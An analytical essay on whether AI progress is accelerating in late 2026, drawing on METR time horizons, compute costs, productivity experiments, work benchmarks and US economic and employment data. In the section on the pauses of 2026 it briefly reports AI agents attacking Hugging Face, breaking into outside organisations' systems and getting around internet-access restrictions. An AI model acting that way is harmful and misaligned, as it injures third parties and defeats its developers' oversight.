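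The 95% figure comes from extrapolating the curve well beyond where METR usually reports it, so it could easily be far off. But it supports Gary Marcus's complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and nobody has published the trend at 95% or 99%. An employer can use a model that fails half the time if the failures are easy to spot, but the model saves no work if a person has to redo the task to check its answer.

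METR's estimates of long time horizons are also imprecise. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and that the apparent acceleration that spring might therefore have been a statistical artefact.

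METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and published the results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models including Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. The ECI implies much the same pace. Naam's rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is that five ECI points go with one doubling of the 80% horizon, so 16 points a year would mean a doubling about every 3.8 months.

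The doubling time is much more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is expected because multiplying all the horizons by the same number does not change their growth rate. The growth rate would be wrong if METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not check whether it had. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that the sample of people was small and biased, and that the tasks are unlike real work because a computer can score them all.

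Companies' own records are better evidence about real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update to its September post of the same title, reports how often the company's agents complete real research tasks alone. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam wrote in September that there was no clear progress on such tasks. These figures do show progress, though staff may also have changed which tasks they gave the agents.

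Applying METR's curve to the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes. OpenAI's agents have therefore become much more likely to complete a long task occasionally, but hardly more reliable on short ones. These estimates come from a rough fit to two points, but Naam also gets an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI, and nine for Google.

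Part of the gap between two hours and a week may come from the people METR timed. Naam notes that METR timed generally skilled programmers, and that a specialist may be up to ten times faster. But the models' judgement also seems to lag behind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

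### How much of the progress comes from compute

A METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in compute didn't cause the speed-up. It roughly estimates that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounts for 80% of the speed-up.

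This is stronger evidence of acceleration than Anthropic itself had published before. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. The speed-up is also easier to see in models that Anthropic hasn't released. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from a jump at Claude Mythos. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam summarises, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

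Even if METR is right, compute could still account for much of the underlying progress. METR's finding concerns only why progress sped up, and Anthropic's compute was growing quickly both before and after October 2025. AI systems that do research also need compute to run, as do the experiments they propose.

### What could limit the next steps

GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train, so a "GPT-6" in the old sense, two hundredfold increases later, would take $2 \times 10^{29}$. The critic who put the hardware for such a model at $360 billion assumed that a developer would use Nvidia systems planned for 2027. Each rack of chips should perform about $1.6 \times 10^{18}$ operations a second and cost about $12 million, including its share of the building. If a training run lasts four months and uses 40% of the chips' capacity, one rack contributes

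$$1.6 \times 10^{18} \times 0.4 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 6.6 \times 10^{24}\ \text{operations}$$

Four months is slightly over $10^7$ seconds, so the developer needs about 30,000 racks, which gives the $360 billion figure. The racks would contain about 17 million processor dies and draw 18 gigawatts, about the output of 18 large nuclear reactors.

However, $360 billion is the price of the whole cluster, not of one training run. If the developer uses the cluster for four years, a four-month training run would account for about $30 billion of that. Calculating at lower precision could reduce the cost further. A developer that already needs a huge cluster to serve its customers might be able to afford such a run.

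Another hundredfold increase in compute would cost $36 trillion at the same prices, or $4.5 trillion if hardware became eight times cheaper. A further hundredfold increase, to a "GPT-8", would cost $450 trillion even with that saving, about four times the world's annual output. Nobody could afford to build such a model unless AI had already made the economy much larger or better methods had replaced most of the extra compute.

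Revenue has helped pay for the increases so far. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. At 3.2-fold a year, revenue would rise a hundredfold in four years, enough to keep pace with one generation every four years. Revenue can't keep growing that fast for long, because the companies would soon need a large share of all the world's spending.

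Text is also limited. A rule of thumb from Hoffmann and colleagues is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which means about 800 trillion tokens for a run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a wide margin of error. Models can train on the same text several times with little loss, so one run of this size may be possible. A run with a hundred times more compute would need about ten times more text. Reinforcement learning eases the shortage mainly for tasks with checkable answers.

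None of these limits seems likely to stop progress immediately. METR saw no evidence at Anthropic that methods, compute or data would be a major obstacle in the next twelve months. METR isn't confident in this because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

### The pauses of 2026

Some of the delay in 2026 was deliberate. In July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks after its own models broke into outside organisations' systems. In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training its most capable models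 after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks no company has solved alignment (making AI reliably do what people intend) well enough to keep scaling at full speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. He also called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

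So far the pauses have been too short to change the trend much. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, stopping all progress for two weeks leaves it about 9% shorter than it would have been. By November OpenAI's researchers were already discussing the ideas behind a GPT-6.2 Astra. The pauses may have a lasting effect on how the researchers spend their time, since OpenAI's documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. A long pause across the industry would matter much more, but a company that stopped alone would risk losing customers to competitors.

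### How to recognise a slowdown

One disappointing release wouldn't be enough to show a slowdown, because the uncertainty interval around a leading model's ECI score can be about seven points wide, or half a year's progress. At 14 points a year, the best score would rise from 167 in September 2026 to about 181 a year later. At the pace before April 2024, it would reach only about 175. That gap of about six points should be visible if several developers' models fall short. On METR's tasks, a time horizon of 40 hours would grow to about 400 hours in a year if it kept doubling every 3.6 months, but to only about 130 hours if the doubling time returned to seven months.

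*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January revision of METR's tasks, predicted a slowdown of this kind in 2026 or 2027. Its argument, similar to Ord's, was that once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of all training compute, developers can't keep scaling it faster than everything else. The 3.6-month figure in METR's November update shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

Public scores can also be misleading. If a company holds back a finished model for safety reasons, its public scores stop rising while its internal models continue to improve. Scores can also keep rising just because developers spend more on running the model for each task. For the economy, a better test is whether the cost of doing a fixed piece of work at 80% or 95% reliability keeps falling. If that cost barely fell for a few years, that would be a real slowdown, even if the best models were still setting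 records.

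## Do more capable models make workers and firms more productive?

Most experiments on AI and productivity compare people who have an AI model with people who don't, so they don't show whether a better model would help more. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, tested this by giving professionals models of very different sizes.

### Giving people larger models

For the 2024 version of *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali hired 300 professional translators, who did 1,800 short translations from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each did one translation unaided and then five with one of 13 randomly assigned language models, except for a control group that had no AI. Having a model cut the time for a ten-minute translation to about seven minutes. Among the people with a model, a tenfold increase in its training compute cut the time by 12.3% and raised earnings per minute, including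 bonuses for good work, by 16.1%. The same increase saved slower translators 21% of their time, compared with 5% for faster ones.

These results are now mostly of historical interest because the largest model in the experiment was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024. Translation also suits language models unusually well. Merali forecast a 6.9% productivity gain for the United States over ten years, assuming the pattern would hold for models trained with up to $10^{30}$ operations. That is about 100,000 times the compute of the largest models he used, while the compute of his 13 models varied by only a little over a hundredfold.

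In December 2025 Merali published a broader experiment under the same title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, averaging about 26 minutes each. One manager's task was to correct a junior analyst's error-filled report on whether a textile company should expand into Greece. He again assigned people at random to one of 13 models or to none. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and $30 if an experienced person in their field graded it at least 5 out of 7.

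People finished tasks about 8% faster for each year newer their model was. Merali divides this gain between compute and better methods. Training compute grew about sixfold a year across his models, and a tenfold increase went with a 6% fall in time, so the growth in compute would explain 4.8 points of a yearly gain of 8.3%. He attributes 56% of the gain to compute and 44% to better methods. But his margin of error for a tenfold increase in compute runs from a 16% fall in time to a 6% rise, so the experiment can't establish that compute helped at all, let alone that it accounted for over half of the gain.

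AI helped much less with tasks that required several steps in other software, such as building a project timeline in a spreadsheet and emailing it. It raised total earnings by $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing, but by only 34 cents a minute on these multi-step tasks, an effect statistically indistinguishable from zero. This result is probably out of date, because the participants had a text chatbot that could not operate the software for them, as current agents can.

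The finding on quality may last longer. Merali also had the models do the analysis and writing tasks alone, and their average grade rose by half a point for every tenfold increase in training compute. The best averaged more than 6 out of 7. People working alone averaged 3.5. People with a model averaged about 4.3 regardless of its training compute, as they improved the drafts of weaker models but made those of stronger models worse.

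Merali suggests that people can improve a draft only if it is not much better than what they would have written. A person with one of the best models could probably have doubled their pay by submitting its answer unchanged, so money can't explain why they didn't. They may not have recognised how good the answer was, or they may have prompted the model poorly. In either case, a firm that buys a better model but has its staff edit the output as before could get work done faster but no better.

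### From half-hour tasks to the whole economy

Merali forecasts a 20% national productivity gain, starting from the finding that people with AI earned 81.3% more per minute, before bonuses. He assumes that tasks will take 8% less time each year and uses the fifth year to represent the decade. This gives a 175% gain, which he treats as a cost saving in Acemoglu's formula. The 81.3% figure is also doubtful.

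The 81.3% comes from dividing a gain of 56 cents a minute by a baseline of 69 cents, which is the regression's estimate for one reference task. But the control group as a whole averaged 98 cents a minute, and the people with AI averaged $1.47, 50% more.

Even 50% overstates the time saved, because a few very fast workers can raise average earnings per minute even when total time doesn't fall. Suppose two people each take 30 minutes over a $15 task, earning 50 cents a minute. With AI, one takes 5 minutes and the other takes 55. The average of their two rates more than triples, to $1.64, but the two tasks still take an hour in total, so an employer who pays by the hour gains nothing. In Merali's experiment, average time fell by only about 6%, or 9% after adjusting for the task, and neither estimate is precise enough to rule out no saving.

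The yearly trend has a related problem. Merali treats people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, so his estimate of progress between models includes some of the benefit of having a model at all, which is already part of the starting figure.

If AI saves 9% of the time at first and the 8% yearly trend continues for five years, tasks take 40% less time. The formula then gives

$$0.199 \times 0.40 \times 0.57 \approx 0.045$$

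or 4.5% over the decade, and about 1% if firms use AI for only 23% of the exposed tasks. These figures may be too low, because they ignore the better quality and because a few very slow people can hide a typical saving. But most of the distance between 4.5% and 20% comes from the choice of measure, with no difference of opinion about how good later models will be.

### Testing whole projects

Some newer tests give a model a larger piece of work and compare the result with a professional's. OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, is the best known. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) describes it as covering 44 occupations, mostly office work, in the nine American sectors that each produce more than 5% of GDP. People in those occupations supplied the tasks, and experts compare the finished work without knowing which version is the model's. OpenAI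 reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals in about 71% of comparisons.

GPT-5.2 succeeded on 2.5% of projects in the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance jobs including architectural drawings, animated advertisements, product designs and data analysis. The typical job took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost the client $200, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Human reviewers open all the files and decide whether a reasonable client would accept them as at least equal to the freelancer's work.

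| Model | Share of projects at a professional standard |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the leaderboard's best score rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in under eight months. Some of this rise came from the testers increasing the spending limit from $30 a project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and adding a second AI agent to criticise the first one's drafts. The leaderboard has no score for GPT-6 Astra or any of the later Fable models.

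GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give such different impressions mainly because they cover different work. GDPval tasks mostly involve producing documents, spreadsheets and slides, which current models do well. Many Remote Labor Index jobs require a model to operate design or video software and deliver a consistent set of files. In the early tests, reviewers rejected 46% of the failed projects for poor quality and 36% because something was missing, with some failing on both counts. Others were inconsistent, such as those showing a house whose design changed from one view to the next. A client won't accept the first 20 seconds of a 60-second advertisement, whereas a memo with one weak paragraph can still be useful.

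Scores on office work have kept rising since GPT-5.2. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5% on multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. Mercor runs the test and sells experts' work to AI developers, so it isn't neutral, but the gap between 75.5% and 15.8% is too wide for bias to explain much of it.

The choice of grader also matters. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers had passed 6.3%. In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model, but produced an attractive picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from the 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI judges are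 bad at using 3D software for the same reasons that AI workers are. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so automatic grading is more reliable for comparing models than for measuring how much work they can do.

METR's time horizons don't predict results on the Remote Labor Index. Models succeed less often on longer software tasks, but their success on the index doesn't fall as projects get longer. Models can finish some digital art in minutes when a person would need hours, but they can't reliably transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly. A time horizon of one working week on software tasks therefore doesn't mean that a model can do a week of an architect's or a composer's work.

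The scores may also make progress look more sudden than it is. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings from experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based job tasks. It found that AI had improved gradually across most tasks, with few abrupt jumps in particular kinds of work. Gradual improvement can still double a score on the Remote Labor Index, because the index gives no partial credit for projects that aren't good enough for a client.

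A 15.8% success rate is worth little to a client who can't tell in advance which projects will succeed. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 on every attempt, each accepted project would cost about $950, while the freelancers charged $633 on average. To match the freelancers, it would have to spend less than $100 per attempt, not counting what the client pays to have the results checked. A firm does much better if it knows that the model is good at, say, logos and sound effects, and gives it only those.

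Even a perfect score on these tests wouldn't mean that a model could replace an employee. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and Mercor's APEX-Agents all use well-defined tasks that need little outside information. Employees often have to find out what a client wants, and the Remote Labor Index excludes jobs that require talking to the client. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index. This is a small test at one unusual employer, but it is among the few results for the newest models.

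Firms also fail to use much of what models can already do. Wan and colleagues estimate that language models could save workers substantial time on at least half their tasks in 47% of American occupations. They also estimate that people rarely use Claude for 79% of the tasks where it could save this much time. Besides physical work, the main obstacles were private data and companies' internal systems, which a chatbot can't reach. The estimates are rough because they come from simulations in which a language model plays the worker. They also concern chatbots, and an agent with access to a company's systems would face fewer of these obstacles.

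### What happened to software developers

Software should show the effects of better models first, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. In the first careful trial, in 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks on large open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20%.

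Those developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown provides almost no evidence about the tools of late 2026. Their misjudgement is more likely to still be relevant, since many claims about AI's benefits rely on users' estimates of how much time they save.

Trials that require people to work without AI get harder to run as AI gets more useful. In METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, many developers no longer wanted to give up AI, and some held back tasks they would have hated to do by hand, probably the ones where AI helped most. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both results were consistent with no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger and decided to redesign the experiment.

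Studies of developers' records avoid this problem, although they can't assign tools at random. A July 2026 study by He et al. found that merged work per developer (code accepted into the product) about doubled at one firm. The largest study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compares each developer who starts using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because developers in the same year who seem not to use AI may be using it privately.

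The study covers three generations of AI coding tools between 2022 and 2026. Tools that complete a line of code as the developer types raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. Adding agents that write code alongside the developer brought the gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone on an assigned task brought it to 180%. Developers may adopt a new tool just when they are about to get busy, which would exaggerate the gain. But Demirer and his co-authors found no such increase when they applied their method to coding tools without AI, and the gains follow the release dates of major models. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that better AI helps programmers write more code.

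In *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), Daniotti and colleagues report a far smaller effect. They estimate that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States but has raised the amount of code people contribute by only 3.6%. The two results are compatible if most developers use AI lightly, for code they would have written anyway, while those who adopt agents change how they work.

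### How the gain shrinks on the way to a product

Code goes through several stages before anyone can use it. Developers group their changes into commits, then submit a pull request, which asks colleagues to check the changes and accept them. Eventually the team packages a finished version as a release. Demirer and colleagues measure the effect of adopting all three generations of tools at each stage:

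| Stage | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The drop in the gain from lines of code to files is the least worrying, since AI can write ten lines where a person would have written two. The doubling that He and co-authors found is similar to the rise in pull requests, the stage where colleagues accept the code. Most of the remaining gain disappears between accepted code and a release. Some of that gain may only be hidden, because a release with twice as many new features still counts as one release.

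Demirer and his co-authors explain the pattern by how badly AI's output substitutes for the human effort at the next stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that the two must go together in fixed proportions. With equal weights, chosen here for simplicity, a single stage looks like this:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

$Y$ is the stage's output, $X$ is the code that reaches it and $H$ is the effort people spend checking that code. All three start at 1. If AI doubles the code and people do the same amount of checking, output rises by 21%. Even unlimited code would raise output by only 26%. An AI that writes code much faster would therefore add very little to output, while one whose code needed less checking could add a lot.

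People can also change how they divide their time. If developers used to split their time equally between writing and checking code, and AI took over all the writing, they could spend twice as long checking. Under the same formula, output could then rise to about 2.5 times its old level. The small increase in releases so far may partly reflect teams that still divide their time as they did before agents. However, not everyone who writes code is good at checking it, and more staff time would not shorten some delays, such as waiting for a customer's approval.

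More releases also don't guarantee more users. The number of new apps has grown quickly in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store since mid-2025, less in Google's Play Store and hardly at all on SourceForge, a site for open-source programs. Total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't increased in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps fail to attract even a modest number of users. The extra apps may be bad, or people may not have found them yet. Total use could also stay flat even if the new apps are good, because people have a limited number of hours to spend on apps.

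Most software that firms depend on never appears in an app store. Demirer and his co-authors could not measure programs that companies sell to other businesses or write for their own use. If a shipping company's programmers use AI to automate its invoices, for example, the gain appears as lower costs in the company's accounts, not in the count of public releases or downloads.

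## Do the gains show in national economic figures?

Savings like the shipping company's should raise national output per hour. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), four economists at the Federal Reserve Board, which runs the US central bank, looked for such gains. Productivity growth has risen in recent years, but they think most of the rise came before generative AI and that AI has contributed little so far. They find that investment in data centres has climbed sharply, and that data centres have pushed up the prices of memory chips and some other inputs by enough to raise overall inflation. AI use is spreading quickly, though most firms use it lightly or not at all. The effects on jobs look small and mixed.

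The paper came out on 12 November 2026, but its authors did most of the analysis in June, before GPT-6 Astra and the strong growth of the summer. They think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity in the longer run.

### Building data centres and using them

AI can raise GDP in two ways that people often confuse. Building a data centre adds to GDP during construction, whether or not anyone later finds a profitable use for it. Using AI also adds to GDP if it helps people produce more per hour. A boom in data centre construction is therefore weak evidence that AI is raising productivity.

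Imports make the effect of construction on GDP smaller than it looks. Suppose an American company building a data centre spends $40 million on American building work and equipment and $60 million on chips from Taiwan. Statisticians add the full $100 million to GDP as investment and subtract the $60 million of imports, so GDP rises by $40 million. *US economy grew more in 3rd quarter than previously estimated* suggests that chip imports probably lowered the first estimate of growth that quarter. But the subtraction only cancels chips already counted as investment, so an imported chip by itself neither raises nor lowers GDP. It can still help American workers produce more later.

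The effect on growth also depends on how much spending rises from one year to the next. If the company spends $150 million in the second year, in the same proportions, its contribution to GDP rises from $40 million to $60 million. If it spends $150 million again in the third year, its contribution stays at $60 million, so it adds nothing to growth that year.

The International Monetary Fund estimates that AI-related investment added 0.5 percentage points to US growth in 2025, according to Gulf News' *AI investment surge lifts productivity but deepens risks for middle-skilled workers* (2026). *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, puts the figure at 0.97 points for the first three quarters of 2025, according to O'Trakoun's *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation* (2026). That estimate counts whole categories of investment, including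 software and research, and much of that spending has nothing to do with AI. Jason Furman of Harvard attributed about 90% of growth in the first half of 2025 to data centres and related investment, but Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* (2026) notes that such calculations don't subtract imported chips.

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) adds up the contributions of software, computers, data centres and power facilities, then subtracts net imports of computers and parts. The total was meaningful from 2025 to early 2026 but varied a lot, because imports offset much of the investment in some quarters. Raw spending figures can also mislead. Amazon spends the most of any company, but servers and networking made up only about a third of its property and equipment at the end of 2025, and much of the rest is warehouses.

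In the third quarter of 2026, investment was still growing at annual rates of 37.4% for computers and 9.6% for software, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026). If computers are about 1% of GDP and software about 2.5%, this investment added roughly 0.6 points to growth before subtracting imports. Without AI, growth would have been lower by less than 0.6 points, because some of the investment came at the expense of other spending. Home building, for example, shrank at a 3.3% rate as data centres competed with it for resources.

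Higher inflation has a similar effect, because the Federal Reserve responds by raising interest rates. Rugaber (2026), in *Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact, steers clear of its inflation*, reports that smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record. Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh expects AI to speed up the discovery of ideas, which could keep growth well above its long-run average. His vice chair, Philip Jefferson, expects any relief from productivity to come "in the future", according to CNA's *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*. He thinks that, for now, AI mainly adds to demand and inflation.

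Wall Street forecasters expect this investment to grow more slowly in 2027. The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (2026) collects their December outlooks, which put GDP growth at 1.9 to 2.5%, down from about 2.6% in 2026. JPMorgan's economists expect only a mild slowdown in AI spending. Bank of America's economists warn that a bust would hurt share prices, consumer spending and jobs, while another year of double-digit investment growth could push up wages and inflation. None of these forecasts is close to transformative growth, though they cover only a single year and forecasters are bad at predicting turning points.

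### What has happened to output per hour

| US measure | Growth, % a year |
|---|---|
| GDP, second quarter of 2026 | 2.2 |
| GDP, third quarter of 2026 | 4.3 |
| Output per hour, third quarter of 2026 | 3.6 |
| Output per hour, year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 |
| Output per hour, since the end of 2019 | 2.2 |
| Output per hour, 2007 to 2019 | 1.5 |

The GDP figures come from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The productivity figures cover businesses other than farms and come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, as reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The quarterly rates show how much the economy would grow in a year at that quarter's pace, so one good quarter can look dramatic.

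The labour bureau calculated these figures before BEA raised third-quarter GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. If all the extra output came from businesses, which produce about three quarters of GDP, productivity growth would rise to nearly 5% for the quarter and about 2.4% for the year. Even then, the yearly rate would be only slightly above the average since 2019, and ChatGPT did not exist for the first three of those years. This supports the Federal Reserve economists' view that most of the pickup has causes other than AI, although AI could have replaced an earlier source of growth that was fading.

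Industry figures support the same conclusion. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) find in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* that productivity has been notably above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022, but a small set of industries accounts for most of the gain. Industries that use AI more have seen faster productivity growth, yet AI use explains little of the national change. Soto and colleagues sort industries into three groups by how exposed their work is to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed industries, such as finance and professional services, but each group's trend has stayed fairly steady over time. If AI had already had a large effect, growth in the most exposed industries should have sped up relative to the others.

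Other factors can raise average productivity. According to Mint, tighter immigration policy has removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low. Their departure raises the average even if no remaining worker produces more. Investment that gives workers more capital also raises output per hour. When researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco removed the effect of investment, the remaining productivity gain was close to zero.

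### How widely and how heavily firms use AI

Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks a large sample of American firms whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Until late 2025, it asked only about using AI to produce goods or services. It now asks about any business function, such as marketing or bookkeeping, and so counts more firms as users. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts the share at about 18% at the end of 2025, under the new question. Under the old question, the share had grown by 68% in the year to September, from about 6% to about 10%. Because the question changed, comparing 10% with 18% would greatly exaggerate how fast adoption grew that autumn.

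The share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, with the survey question unchanged, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). At that pace, half of firms would be using AI by about the spring of 2031. Goldman Sachs expects the productivity boom to begin when roughly half of firms use AI. The pace may be misleading, though, because the survey counts all firms equally regardless of size, and large firms use AI more.

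Surveys of executives find much higher adoption. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* summarizes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, in which 69% of firms report using AI. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) also finds that adoption among American firms is already wide but shallow. The executives perceive larger productivity gains than the measured ones. Patria.cz's *Umělá inteligence jde zatím jen po povrchu*, a Czech summary of this research, puts the gains at more than 2% in finance and highly skilled services. It also reports that many firms rent AI by subscription instead of buying equipment, and that firms spending nothing on AI blame outdated systems, untrained staff and fear of data misuse.

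Light use limits the gain we could expect in national figures. Realtid's *AI ökar tempot*, a Swedish press account of American research, reports that 41% of US workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, but in only about 6% of all working hours. If AI made those hours 30% more productive, which is a generous assumption, national output per hour would be 1.8% higher. Spread over the three years since ChatGPT's release, that is 0.6 percentage points a year. A 15% gain would give 0.3 points a year, which fits the estimate of 0.25 to 0.5 points that Realtid cites.

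The revenue of AI developers is another rough check, because firms don't usually keep paying for something they find useless. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026) relies on unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about the figure. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026) cites one unnamed source for the end of July. If both reports are right, the two companies earn about $135 billion a year, or 0.4% of a US GDP of roughly $32 trillion. Some of this money comes from customers abroad, and a "run rate" multiplies a recent month's sales by twelve. Customers may also get much more from AI than they pay for it. If they get three times as much, the total benefit is about 1.2% of GDP, again too little to be obvious in the growth figures. Anthropic listed its shares in November, so its audited accounts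 should soon make unsourced reports of its revenue unnecessary.

### Whether AI has reduced employment

The most cited evidence of job losses comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford. Using payroll records covering millions of American workers, they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022, after accounting for other changes at each firm. Experienced workers in the same jobs saw no such fall. In their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, the gap had widened to 19%.

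Even a gap this large could be invisible in national employment figures. If these young people are 2% of all workers, which is a rough guess, employing 19% fewer of them lowers total employment by about 0.4%, and by less if some find other work. The gap could also have other causes. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just as technology firms, which employ many young people in exposed jobs, were ending a hiring spree. The comparison within firms removes part of this problem, but firms could still have cut their junior programmers for reasons unrelated to AI.

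*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their time, but the study ruled out average effects larger than 1% on earnings or hours. The data end in 2024, so they cover chatbots rather than today's agents. The study is most informative about people who already had jobs, while the American study found its effect among people trying to start a career. Both could be right if employers keep their staff and hire fewer beginners.

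Some later work supports this explanation. Soto and colleagues cite research on American CVs and job advertisements which found that firms that adopted AI hired fewer junior workers but did not lay off more of them. Official figures for September 2026 also show layoffs little changed, at 1.6 million. In Sweden, the share of newly qualified programmers from vocational colleges who found jobs fell from 90% to 69% in three years, according to Realtid, which also reports that young American graduates have consistently had higher unemployment than the workforce as a whole. The Swedish drop is striking because programming is the work AI does best, but that figure alone is not enough to separate the effect of AI from that of a weak market for programmers.

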